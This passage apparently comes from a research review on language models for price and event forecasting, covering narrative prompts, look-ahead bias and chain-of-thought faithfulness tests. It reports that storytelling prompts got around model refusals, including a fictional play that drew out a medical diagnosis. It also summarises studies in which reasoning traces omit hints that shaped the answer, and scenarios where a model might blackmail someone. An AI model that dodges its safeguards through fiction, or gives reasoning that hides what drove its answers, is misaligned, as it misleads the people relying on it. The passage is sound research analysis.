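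Here the whole reasoning trace can influence the numerical model, whereas in Verbal Technical Analysis only three numbers reach it. To test whether the instruction affects the forecasts, Zhang and colleagues replaced its statement about the size of the effect with five others, ranging from the smallest effect to the largest. The forecasts moved in the expected direction 97% of the time.

The version trained with reasoning traces had an average CRPS about 6% lower than a version trained by the same method without them, on event-driven forecasts from five fields (solar power, electricity load, traffic, finance and climate). In the cases examined, reasoning helped most when the model had to work out an effect that the event description didn't state, or weigh events that had opposite effects.

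Chronos-2 without a language model, trained on the same series, had an average CRPS of 0.129, against 0.116 for the full system. A 6% gain from reasoning implies that the full system would score about 0.123 without it. By this rough calculation, reasoning accounts for a little over half of the improvement over Chronos-2, and the event text and the combined design account for the rest. When Zhang and colleagues trained the language model to write the forecasts itself, its average CRPS was 0.308, far worse than Chronos-2 alone.

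Part of the 6% may come from extra information in training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the example traces with access to the future values, though it was instructed not to cite them. The version with reasoning therefore learned from descriptions of how each event had turned out, which the other version never received.

The average also depends very little on the finance results. On the finance series, which cover American shares and Bitcoin, the full system's CRPS was 0.022, compared with 0.025 for Chronos-2 alone. On solar power, the full system's CRPS was 0.357. Finance therefore makes up only about 4% of the five-field total, while solar power makes up 62%. Even if reasoning had halved the finance error, the average would have fallen by less than 4%.

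## Storytelling prompts and analyst-style prompts

A user who cannot retrain a model can still use the prompt to change what the model writes before a forecast. Two types of prompt that do this became well known in 2024. Narrative prompts put the forecast inside a story, and analyst-style prompts have the model work through a company's accounts as a financial analyst would.

### Inflation figures in a speech by Jerome Powell

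The claim that stories improve forecasts comes from Pham and Cunningham, who questioned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the spring of 2023 about events in 2022, which came after the models' training data ended. In their main economic prompt, Jerome Powell gives a speech that goes through inflation and unemployment month by month, from September 2021 to August 2022, and ends with an outlook and possible interest rate changes. The prompt does not use the word "predict" and includes the figures only as a detail of the scene. In a second version, an unnamed economist reads the figures to undergraduates. A third version returns to Powell but adds that Russia has invaded Ukraine and that the United States and Europe are leading an embargo on Russian oil and gas.

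When Pham and Cunningham asked directly, neither model gave a single figure in 100 trials. The stories did produce figures, and these are the results for GPT-4:

| Prompt | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | No figures | No figures |
| Economist and students | Range of answers includes the actual rate in only 4 months | Median closer than GPT-3.5's, but wrong from about March 2022 |
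| Powell | Actual rate is among the outliers in 8 months | Median follows the actual decline, and the range includes the actual rate in every month |
| Powell, with news of the invasion | Median lower, and too low | Less accurate than without the news |

Powell's inflation figures were closer to the University of Michigan's survey of what consumers expected than to actual inflation. They also varied widely. For October 2021, the middle 90% of GPT-4's answers ran from 2.5% to 6.25%, which only just includes the actual rate of 6.2%. If the answers were spread evenly over that range, their CRPS would be about 1.2. A forecaster who repeated August's rate of 5.3% would have scored better, at 0.9.

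The unemployment forecasts were more successful. But unemployment had been falling since the spring of 2020, so simply extending the trend might have worked as well, and Pham and Cunningham did not make that comparison.

The economic results show that asking for a story can get a forecast from a model that otherwise refuses to give one. There were no direct forecasts for comparison, so these results can't be used to judge whether the story made the forecast more accurate.

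### Predicting the Academy Awards

The award predictions do allow a comparison. The direct prompt listed the nominees for a 2022 Academy Award and asked which was most likely to win, given the "buzz" around them and patterns from earlier years. The narrative prompt described a family watching the ceremony on television as the presenter reads out the same names and announces the winner. The table shows how often the model named the actual winner under each prompt.

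| Award (winner) | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, story | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting Actor (Troy Kotsur) | 1% | 2% | 25% | 100% |
| Actor (Will Smith) | 17% | 80% | 19% | 97% |
| Supporting Actress (Ariana DeBose) | 34% | 73% | 35% | 99% |
| Actress (Jessica Chastain) | at most 32% | at most 31% | 13% | 42% |
| Picture (*CODA*) | 0% | 0% | 2% | 18% |

GPT-4 did much better with the story in all five categories, although it still usually got Best Picture wrong. The story also made GPT-3.5 give some wrong answers more consistently, such as naming J. K. Simmons as the supporting actor winner in 83% of trials.

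The 100 trials for each award repeat one question with one correct answer, so the whole test covers only five outcomes. A model that nearly always gives the same answer for an award will score close to 0% or 100% on it.

### Why the stories seemed to work

Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI made its models less likely to make predictions because its rules restrict tailored financial advice and gambling. Asking for fiction may get around this. In another of their examples, GPT-4 declined to diagnose a user with a headache and blood in the urine. When they asked for a scene from a Tennessee Williams play about a man with similar symptoms, the doctor in the scene suggested an infection, kidney stones or cancer.

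The award results support this explanation, because refusals and answers that named several nominees both counted as misses. On Best Actor, GPT-3.5 refused the direct question in 28 trials and named several people in 55. In the other 17 it always named Will Smith, the correct answer, so the story could not have improved its accuracy when it chose one person. GPT-4 was right in 19 of its 26 single choices (73%) with the direct prompt and in all 97 with the story.

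Refusals explain only part of the difference between the two prompts. For Best Actress, GPT-4 refused the direct question in 40 trials, and 13 of the remaining 60 answers (22%) named Chastain. The story prompt raised this to 42%. The most common single choice was right for Best Actor and Best Supporting Actress under both prompts, but for Best Actress it was right only under the story prompt.

Another possible explanation is that a story leads the model to draw on different knowledge. A speech by Powell resembles real speeches that contain economic figures, and GPT-4 did better with Powell than with the unnamed economist. But those prompts also differed in their dates. Powell speaks in October 2022, after all the months in question, while the economist's lecture has no date. The results with the news about Ukraine are also evidence against this explanation. An oil and gas embargo should raise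 expected inflation, but adding the news to the prompt lowered the median forecast and made it less accurate.

A story might also change how much the model's answers vary. In the award scenes, the presenter has to announce one winner, which may concentrate the answers on the one the model already finds most likely. This helps when that answer is right, as with Kotsur for GPT-4, and hurts when it is wrong, as with Simmons for GPT-3.5. When GPT-3.5 forecast inflation by writing Powell's speech, its answers varied widely. Their range included the actual rate in every month, but the typical answer was not clearly close to it.

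A model's output can also change when the prompt reveals that someone will use it to predict stock returns or earnings, as Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) found in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*. A storytelling prompt partly hides that purpose. Pham and Cunningham tested only OpenAI's models and could not separate these explanations. A better test would use questions that models are willing to answer with either kind of prompt.

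### The same questions with and without a story

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, ran a test of this kind with 12 models and 464 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Both prompts included the same summaries of up to 30 news articles. Each model answered every question five times, and Lu scored the median probability.

Lu's "direct" prompt is actually a chain-of-thought prompt. It has the model start from how often similar events happen, list the strongest arguments on each side, and adjust its estimate before giving a probability. With the narrative prompt, the model writes a film script of under 150 words, set the day after the question is settled. In the script, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, two well-known forecasting experts, look back at the event and state the probability their models had given it.

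The table gives Brier scores (always answering 50% would score 0.25). In each cell, the first score is for the analytical prompt and the second is for the script. The 82 economics and finance questions are part of the main set of 334.

| Model | Main set (334) | Economics and finance (82) | Later questions (130) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 → 0.199 | 0.135 → 0.294 | 0.138 → 0.154 |
| o3-pro | 0.139 → 0.203 | 0.144 → 0.282 | 0.131 → 0.172 |
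| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 → 0.184 | 0.174 → 0.255 | 0.158 → 0.169 |
| o4-mini | 0.159 → 0.198 | 0.167 → 0.302 | 0.163 → 0.198 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 → 0.269 | 0.193 → 0.239 | 0.184 → 0.268 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 → 0.235 | 0.204 → 0.303 | 0.180 → 0.269 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 → 0.194 | 0.195 → 0.244 | 0.177 → 0.213 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 → 0.187 | 0.194 → 0.241 | 0.193 → 0.190 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.195 → 0.242 | 0.205 → 0.281 | 0.189 → 0.221 |
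| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.195 → 0.245 | 0.190 → 0.339 | 0.199 → 0.227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.207 → 0.218 | 0.217 → 0.292 | 0.215 → 0.179 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.274 → 0.305 | 0.259 → 0.299 | 0.278 → 0.307 |

(Lu's breakdown by topic appears to swap o3-pro's scores for the two prompts, since they match its overall scores only when exchanged. The table corrects this.)

The script did worse for 11 of the 12 models on the main set and for 10 on the later questions. The exceptions were both Qwen models. On economics and finance questions, it did worse for all 12, and nine of them would have scored better by answering 50% every time. The average score on these questions worsened from 0.190 to 0.281 in the main set, but only from 0.180 to 0.214 on the 34 economics questions in the later set.

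This is fairly strong evidence against a general benefit from stories, and it fits the refusal explanation. Almost all the models answered the analytical prompt, so there were few refusals for a story prompt to prevent. Lu reports refusals only from the two DeepSeek models, on nine questions about China and Taiwan.

But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, because the script also leaves much less room to weigh the evidence and oddly says that the experts' models are never wrong. The two Claude models became too cautious, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time, although that claim might be expected to push the probabilities towards 0% or 100%. A fairer comparison would allow a story as long as the analysis, or put the analysis inside the story.

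Lu also concludes that professional forecasters are still far ahead of the models, but compares the experts' median Brier score across questions, 0.0225, with o3's average, 0.1352. The experts' average was 0.1573, on 157 of the 334 questions. On the 130 later questions, the experts averaged 0.1222 on the 41 they answered, and o3-pro averaged 0.1307 on all 130. These averages do not show who was better, because the models answered more questions than the experts.

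### From event probabilities to prices

A forecaster can estimate the probability of an event well and still forecast the price badly. One of Lu's questions was whether Tesla's shares would close at $230 or more on 30 September 2024. Suppose two forecasters assume the closing price is normally distributed. One expects $232 with a standard deviation of $4, and the other expects $240 with a standard deviation of $20. Both give a 69% chance of a close above $230. If the shares close at $250, both get a Brier score of 0.096, although the first forecaster missed the price by $18 and the second by $10.

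The questions also differ in how useful the news is to a forecaster. A report that a company is running out of cash may help a lot in predicting whether it will file for bankruptcy next month, but much less in predicting the share price's next move, because the price will usually have fallen already. Lu's results therefore make it less likely that a story would help with prices, but they don't measure its effect on a price series.

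### Working through a company's accounts

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, tested a more disciplined kind of writing. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a company's balance sheet and income statement and asked whether its earnings would rise or fall the next year. They removed the company's name, replaced the years with labels such as t and t−1, and put all the accounts in the same format. They gave the model no news or management commentary.

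With a simple prompt, the model correctly predicted the direction of earnings 52% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% with a chain-of-thought prompt that told the model to follow the steps of a human analyst, which were to identify notable trends in the accounts, calculate financial ratios, and interpret them together before making a prediction.

| Forecast | Direction of earnings correct |
|---|---|
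| Last year's change continues | 49% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 52% |
| Analysts, within a month of the accounts | 53% |
| Analysts, up to three months after | 56% |
| Analysts, four to six months after | 57% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step prompt | 60% |
| Neural network trained on the same kind of accounts | 60% |

The comparison with analysts used 39,533 annual results from 1983 to 2021, so the eight-point gain over the simple prompt is unlikely to be due to chance. The neural network was scored on a larger sample of about 150,000 results, where GPT-4 with the step-by-step prompt was also right about 60% of the time. Analysts normally forecast the amount of earnings, so Kim and colleagues worked out the direction from the median forecast.

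The neural network reached 60% without writing any text, but unlike GPT-4, it had learned from five years of earlier results before each forecast. The steps seem to have helped GPT-4 use information in the accounts that it missed with the simple prompt. GPT-3.5 did considerably worse, while Google's Gemini Pro was about as accurate as GPT-4.

Unlike a story about Powell, the written steps record figures calculated from the accounts. Suppose a company's sales rise from 200 to 220 while its operating profit falls from 20 to 18, so that its profit margin falls from 10% to 8.2%. Once the model has written down the margin, it can use it in its forecast without recalculating it, and a reader can check the calculation. A story in which the chief executive announces record profits adds a claim that does not follow from the accounts, and the model may then fit its forecast to the invention. However,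 a ratio helps only if it is correct, and both Yang and the study of Spanish shares found frequent mistakes in models' arithmetic.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the written analysis contained useful information. They converted it into numerical vectors and trained a neural network to predict earnings from these alone. The network was right 59% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4. The analysis therefore contains most of the information in the forecast, but this does not prove that it produced the forecast. The model could have arrived at "rise" early and then generated an analysis to match. Giving the model the finished ratios and asking for a direct answer would also separate the value of the ratios from the value of reasoning about them.

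### Later doubts about the earnings result

Later papers are more cautious. *Caution Ahead* (2025) reports that language models are extremely poor at numerical reasoning and that look-ahead bias may explain much of their apparent skill in accounting and finance. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found that models can recall exact economic figures from before their training ended. Kim and colleagues, however, report that GPT-4 could not identify the anonymous companies and did about as well on 2023 earnings, which came after its training data. Wang and Brorsson (2025) tested calculation and prediction in *Can Large language model analyze financial statements well?* and found limitations as well as promise.

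The earnings result is also less settled than its fame suggests. SUERF, a European forum for research on money and finance, has temporarily withdrawn a policy brief by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev on the same subject for revision, at the author's request. In October 2025, the three also withdrew *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), their earlier paper on using ChatGPT to summarise company reports, after a co-author could not reproduce its key results. That notice concerns only the earlier paper and is not evidence that the earnings result is wrong, but an independent replication would be especially useful.

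A reliable earnings forecast is not enough to forecast a share price, because the price also depends on what investors already expect. If investors expect profits to rise by 20% and profits rise by only 10%, the share price may well fall. Khaybullina (2026), in *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, tested whether six small language models respond to the difference between actual and expected earnings. The study used invented announcements that separately varied whether earnings beat the analysts' consensus, whether the share price had recently been rising, and whether the commentary sounded positive or negative without adding any information.

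In five of the six models, the tone of the commentary moved the forecast more than the earnings surprise did. The recent price trend also outweighed the surprise in five of the six. The models answered directly, so the experiment doesn't show whether a step-by-step prompt would help. A natural next test would be to tell the models to subtract expected earnings from reported earnings before forecasting. Some models might get the subtraction wrong, since their accuracy on a simple check of the numbers ranged from 51% to 96%.

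## Tests for memory of past prices

When a language model forecasts prices for a date that its training data covers, that data may include the outcome. The model's accuracy can then come from memory, which is the main form of look-ahead bias. To guard against this, Chen and Wang masked company names in news, and Kim and colleagues masked them in financial accounts. Reading the model's reasoning is a poor safeguard, because a model can write a sensible argument for a price rise it has memorized.

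### Two ways to forecast a jump in Kodak's shares

On 28 July 2020, the photography company Eastman Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave that day's headline, "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients", to Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data ends in December 2023. The model rated the news "good" for the share price with a confidence of 1.0, on the grounds that the loan "boosts prospects". The next day, the shares traded about 318% higher.

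The news did not justify complete confidence in another rise. Someone who read the headline that evening could have inferred that the loan would raise Kodak's profits, but they would also have read that the price had already tripled, so it could have fallen next.

A model that has read later articles doesn't need to infer the price change from the news. Gao and colleagues also gave Llama only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the price had gone up, gone down or was "unknown". Llama gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. The remark about prospects would read the same whether the rating came from the news or from this memory.

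Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested nine models on 477 yes-or-no forecasting questions. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some questions were settled before any model's training data ended, and the rest were settled after every model's training data ended. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two sets. Human forecasters scored about the same on both sets (0.232 and 0.243), so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap.

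One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. A Gemini model reasoned that such ceasefires are rare, suggested a starting point of 10% to 20%, and answered 4%. The argument is reasonable, but a reader can't tell whether the model also remembered that no ceasefire came. More than 98% of the models' reasoning traces under the 2023 instruction contained no reference to later events, yet the gap remained.

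### What GPT-4o could recall

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for economic and market figures for given dates from about 1990 onwards, without supplying any data. The version they used has training data up to October 2023. The table compares its average errors for dates before and after that cutoff.

| Figure | Error before the cutoff | Error after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
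| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| Ten-year government bond yield | 0.06 points | 0.49 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.66 points |
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.70% |
| Dow Jones, daily close | 0.47% | 13.03% |
| Nasdaq Composite, daily close | 1.80% | 19.75% |

The stock index errors after the cutoff are large partly because GPT-4o had no recent price to start from. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues supplied the previous two closes of the S&P 500, the error after the cutoff was 0.63%, close to the 0.50% before it. A forecast of no change would also have a small error. Memory shows more clearly in the direction of the daily move, which GPT-4o got right 80.8% of the time before the cutoff and 57.1% after. A test that supplies recent prices and scores only the price error could therefore miss the memory almost entirely.

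Recall was strongest for well-known companies and recent years. Over roughly the ten years before the cutoff, GPT-4o gave the right direction for 77% of monthly price changes at large companies, 65% at medium-sized ones and 53% at small ones. Its average error in recalling month-end share prices was 0.37% for Meta but 38% for Apple. Almost all of the wrong Apple prices were too low, perhaps because they were adjusted for later share splits.

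GPT-4o was told to ignore everything after 2010. When the instruction was only in the system message, which sets general rules for a conversation, the model's average error on later GDP growth was 0.05 points, so it was clearly still using what it had memorized. When the instruction was also in the user's message, the model declined to answer for 38 of 51 quarters and missed by 0.59 points on the other 13. These worse answers don't show how well it would forecast a quarter it had never read about.

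### Identifying a masked company

Masking often fails with long texts. Lopez-Lira and colleagues took the opening statements of chief executives on earnings calls and removed names, places, dates and figures. One statement still mentioned production delays, a large order and a network of design centres, and GPT-4o correctly identified the company as the furniture company Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018.

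Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, masked news about S&P 500 companies and had models choose which of four companies in the same sector the news was about. The models were "decision models", which return probabilities for set questions and write no text. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested masked data on Chinese shares. The data contained only prices, trading volumes and measures calculated from them.

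| Masked material | Model | Company identified |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statements, Apple, Meta and Microsoft | GPT-4o | 100% |
| Opening statements, large companies | GPT-4o | 66% |
| Opening statements, small companies | GPT-4o | 32% |
| A month of headlines about one company | GPT-4o | 21% |
| News, choice of four companies | Commercial decision models | 62% to 74% |
| News, choice of four companies | Laya, an open decision model | 32% |
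| Price and volume data | Ten leading models | at most 3% |

In the choice of four, a guess based only on how much news each company usually gets would be right 28% of the time.

A model can identify a company without remembering its returns. GPT-4o identified Meta in every statement but got the quarter and year right in only 2.6% of them. It identified companies in masked headlines more often when the headlines came from after its training cutoff (29%) than before it (21%), so general knowledge of a business can be enough to identify it. Dehkordi and colleagues found that restoring the company names did not improve the stock rankings of the model that identified companies best.

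A model's memory of a company may affect the reasons it gives more than its returns. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a model that could see the ticker symbols called one company a "defensive blue-chip", although its data contained nothing about the business. With the symbols hidden but the same numbers supplied, it made no trades in any of the 25 trials. But in the main test of one model, which could look up market data with tools, the median return was −2.1% with names and dates visible and −1.8% with both hidden.

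Masking can also remove information that a forecaster should use. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a headline about Instagram testing a feature while TikTok's future is uncertain. With both names masked, the model can't tell that a dominant company may gain from a rival's trouble. Leaving the numbers in keeps more information but makes the company easier to identify. *CAME* (2026), a study of revenue forecasts, warns that exact reporting periods and revenue levels may still identify a company whose name is hidden.

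Researchers can test a mask before relying on it. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) tests each masked text by prompting a language model to identify the company, industry and date. The text passes only if the model identifies neither the company nor the date. A failure to identify them is still weak evidence that the mask works, because a different prompt might succeed.

### A statistical test for look-ahead bias

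A model may remember an outcome without using the memory in its forecast. Gao and colleagues designed a test for whether it does. The first version, from December 2025, estimated the chance that the prompt had been in the training data. The revision of June 2026 measures recall of the outcome itself, using the question about Kodak with only a name and a date. The model's recall is

L = P(up) + P(down),

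which is near 1 if the model commits to a direction and near 0 if it answers "unknown".

To see why L should matter, let the outcome again be m + ε, the best available forecast plus a surprise with variance σ². A forecast that includes some memory of the surprise is m + γLε, where γ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the memory gets into the forecast. The forecast misses by (1 − γL)ε, so

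expected squared error = σ²(1 − γL)².

If γ is 0, recall makes no difference to accuracy. If γ is 0.5, the expected squared error is σ² for dates the model can't recall and only 0.25σ² for dates it recalls fully. Forecasts that work better where recall is higher are therefore a sign of bias. In practice, Gao and colleagues estimate

outcome = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × L + β₃ × (forecast × L) + error,

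along with adjustments for each company and date, and treat a positive β₃ as evidence of bias.

The test was first applied to 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023, which Llama rated as good, neutral or bad. For each step up in the rating, next-day returns were 0.14 percentage points higher when L was 0 and 0.30 points higher when L was 1. An increase of one standard deviation in L added 0.067 points to this difference, or 32% of the rating's average effect. Llama then predicted companies' investment in things like buildings and equipment from 106,994 earnings calls, where the same increase in L added 12%.

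The model's recall included real outcomes. When it was given no headline, its answers about direction predicted returns in the half of the sample with higher L, but not in the other half. In 2024, after the cutoff, L was below 0.0001 in all 7,806 cases.

The link between L and accuracy could have causes other than memory. L was highest in 2020, when markets were unusually volatile. If share prices react more strongly to news in volatile periods, β₃ will be positive even without memory. Adjusting for each date's average return doesn't remove this effect.

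Familiarity with a subject may also help a model forecast outcomes it hasn't seen. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, tested four recent models on prediction-market questions that were still open. A model's forecasts were closer to the market's probability when it recalled similar past events better. Leaked outcomes can't explain this link because the questions hadn't been resolved, but agreement with the market is only a stand-in for accuracy.

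Gao and colleagues found no significant β₃ after the cutoff, as they expected. This adds little evidence, because L varied too little in that period for the test to have had much chance of detecting an effect. A more informative result is that the headline ratings still predicted returns in 2024. Their effect was 0.44 percentage points per step, compared with an average of 0.21 before the cutoff. The investment forecasts also still worked, although their effect fell from 0.55 to 0.23 points. Memory therefore seems to explain only part of the model's apparent skill.

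The test can also miss severe leakage in numerical forecasts. Suppose m has a standard deviation of 0.05 and ε has one of 1, as in the earlier example of daily returns, and let x = γL. The slope of the outcome on the forecast is then

(0.0025 + x) / (0.0025 + x²).

This value is 1 when the forecast contains no memory of the surprise, 8.2 when it contains a tenth of it, and 1 again when it contains all of it. Gao and colleagues assume in their proof that the slope does not fall as recall increases. This assumption is more plausible for ratings such as good, neutral and bad, which can't grow with the size of the remembered move.

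### Rewriting the news, waiting for new data, or forecasting live

Lopez-Lira and colleagues propose a method that goes further than masking, in which GPT-4o first rewrites a headline as a general account of its economic effects and a smaller model then removes the names. "Amazon Launches Kindle in Mexico" becomes a passage about a company that launches a product in a new location, reaches more customers and lowers its unit costs. GPT-4o was given such passages about seven large technology companies and predicted the direction of the day's price move correctly 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the company. It never identified the exact date and rarely identified the year, but it still recognised Tesla in 52% of cases and Apple in 45%.

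Those identification tests can't detect whether GPT-4o's memory of past prices influenced the economic accounts it wrote. It had access to the original headlines when it wrote them, and nearly all the headlines came from its training period. If it remembered that a company's shares fell, it might have emphasized risks more, and that emphasis would remain after the names were removed. It would be safer to use a model with an earlier cutoff for the rewriting. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also did not compare these forecasts with forecasts from the original headlines, so it is unknown how much useful detail the rewriting removed.

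Testing only on dates after the cutoff prevents this kind of memory without changing the text, but it leaves much less data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues had only five quarters of GDP growth after GPT-4o's cutoff, and only one of Zhu and colleagues' ten short test periods fell after the cutoff of the model they studied most closely. Each new model shortens the usable period. Detecting a useful gain from reasoning about stock returns may take many years of data.

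Researchers must also know a model's training cutoff. Dehkordi and colleagues tested models on news from January to July 2026, but all the models came out after that period, and the makers of the commercial ones do not disclose their training data. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) argue that economists can manage leakage through their choice of model and research design. One option is a model trained only on text from before a given date. Gao and colleagues mention one with 4 billion parameters, but it is small compared with leading reasoning models, so its results might not apply to them.

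Live forecasting avoids uncertainty about the model's training cutoff, because researchers record the forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk did this with Spanish shares, and *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does it with economic indicators. However, collecting a year of daily returns this way takes a year, and the model may be out of date by then.

Live tests also need a plan fixed in advance, or researchers may report only the version that happened to work. Dehkordi and colleagues trained one model of their own, whose rankings had an information coefficient of 0.065 in the last quarter of 2025. They fixed their analysis before looking at the 2026 returns, for which the coefficient fell to 0.020. In October 2026 they registered a live test, which they have not yet run.

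### Could reasoning help a model remember?

Written reasoning gives a model more opportunity than a direct answer does to identify the event behind masked news. Given masked news of a government loan to a photography company, a model might write that this sounds like Kodak in July 2020, then recall that the share price jumped. If this happens often, tests on old data will make reasoning look more useful for forecasting than it is.

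This is only a hypothesis for financial forecasts, but research on factual questions makes it plausible. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that turning reasoning on lets models answer simple factual questions that they otherwise almost never get right. One cause is that writing down related facts helps the model retrieve the answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also concludes that reasoning mainly helps models recall facts already stored in them. But a false fact in the reasoning makes a false answer more likely, so a model that mistakes one company for another could forecast worse after reasoning.

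The closest test on forecasts produced the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Li and colleagues found that when models were not told to ignore later knowledge, chain-of-thought prompts made forecasts worse on questions settled before the models' cutoffs and better on those settled afterwards. They suggest that writing out steps interrupts direct recall of the answer.

However, when both groups had the instruction, models trained to reason had a larger advantage on the old questions than other models did. The gap in Brier scores was 0.086 for the reasoning models and 0.064 for the others with direct answers, and 0.097 and 0.067 with a chain-of-thought prompt. This doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the three reasoning models may have remembered more than the other six. The gap was much smaller for business questions (0.010) than for geopolitical ones (0.111), and none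 of the questions asked for a series of prices.

A direct test would run one model with reasoning on and off, on similar questions from before and after its cutoff, and calculate

(gain from reasoning before the cutoff) − (gain from reasoning after the cutoff).

A clearly positive result would suggest that reasoning helps the model recall outcomes. Researchers could also let the model reason before asking it Gao and colleagues' question about a name and a date. Their measure uses only the probabilities of the first word of the answer, so it would miss anything the model can recall only after writing about the company.

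## Changing the reasoning to see whether the forecast changes

If a forecast depends on the reasoning trace Z, replacing Z with another text should change the forecast. The experimenter keeps the prices, the instruction and the model's other knowledge fixed, so any change beyond random variation between samples must come from the text.

Take the trace that argued for a repeating pattern in the invented share's price and a forecast of 104. Suppose an experimenter rewrites the trace so that it supports 100. A model that relies entirely on the text will now answer 100. A model that got its number from the prices, and wrote an argument to go with it, will still answer 104. If the two texts support the values t₁ and t₂, and the forecasts are y₁ and y₂, the weight the model puts on the text is

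w = (y₁ − y₂) / (t₁ − t₂).

An answer of 102.8 after the edit would give a weight of 1.2 / 4, or 0.3.

Readers can't determine this weight from the original trace, because both models gave the same argument and the same number before the edit. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) therefore distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. Faithfulness based on consistency requires the answer to agree with the reasoning. Faithfulness based on intervention is stricter, because the answer must also follow the reasoning after someone changes it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) measures the gap between the two. A large gap means that a model's answers agreed with its original reasoning but did not change to match the edited reasoning.

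### Edits to reasoning on other tasks

Most experiments of this kind use questions with a single correct answer. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) reviews many of them, which show that hints and stereotypes planted in a prompt can change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning, and that edits to the reasoning often leave the answer unchanged. In the paper's own experiment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read a smaller model's traces and predicted which parts of the prompt had determined its answers. A copy of the smaller model, trained for this task, made better predictions from the same traces. The traces therefore contained some information about what influenced the answers that a reader could not get from the ordinary meaning of the words. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) examined the internals of five models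 and also found that concepts that affected the answer did not always appear in the written reasoning.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaces the whole reasoning trace with an ellipsis or adds a mistake that implies the opposite answer, as Lanham and colleagues did in 2023. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) instead inserts a hint at the start of the trace and lets the model continue. The hints affected the models' outputs, but the outputs did not mention this influence.

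The effect of an edit can depend on where the new text comes from. *Thought Branches* (2025) used scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other traces had little effect on how often it did so. New sentences sampled from the same model at the same point had much larger effects, and in some cases the behaviour disappeared. Models often ignored or quickly overrode text that did not fit. They may do this without noticing the edit, since *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models were only slightly able to detect such changes.

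The position of the edit matters too. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) alters the model's reasoning at one of five points and lets the model continue from there, so it can correct the error. An unchanged answer could therefore mean that the model ignored its reasoning, or that it reasoned well enough to recover.

### Forecasts of events

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports related tests on two models trained to forecast world events from news articles. The models gave a short written answer to each question, such as a name, and stated the probability that it was correct.

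In a test of the smaller model, articles were removed one at a time from the prompts for 354 questions. Removing an article changed the stated probability by more than five percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the original prompt.

Some of the 107 cases may be noise, because each probability was an average of only three runs. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 10 × √(2/3), or about 8 points. The difference would then exceed 5 points more than half the time even if the article had no influence.

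The traces more often mentioned strong new evidence when it influenced the forecast. When Sarfati and colleagues added a misleading article to each of 489 questions, the model's forecast followed the article and its reasoning cited it on 81% of questions. On only 2.5%, the forecast followed the article but the reasoning didn't mention it.

The larger model was also given an empty reasoning trace, which forced it to answer at once. On 67% of questions, this immediate answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time. So for most questions, the model had in effect chosen its answer before it wrote anything. A price forecast, unlike these answers, can change by a small amount, so reasoning could adjust the initial number without replacing it.

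### Time-R1 with its reasoning removed, borrowed or reversed

The developers of Time-R1 tested this on numerical series in *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning*. They compared the model's normal forecasts with forecasts made under three other conditions:

- **No reasoning:** they changed the training reward so that it no longer encouraged reasoning, and the model gave its forecast directly.
- **Borrowed reasoning:** they kept the past values but replaced each trace with one that Time-R1 had written for another sample in the same dataset.
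- **Reversed conclusions:** they rewrote each trace so that, for example, a rising trend became a falling one or a seasonal pattern disappeared, while the format and style stayed the same.

The table shows the MSE with the model's own reasoning and the increase under each of the other conditions.

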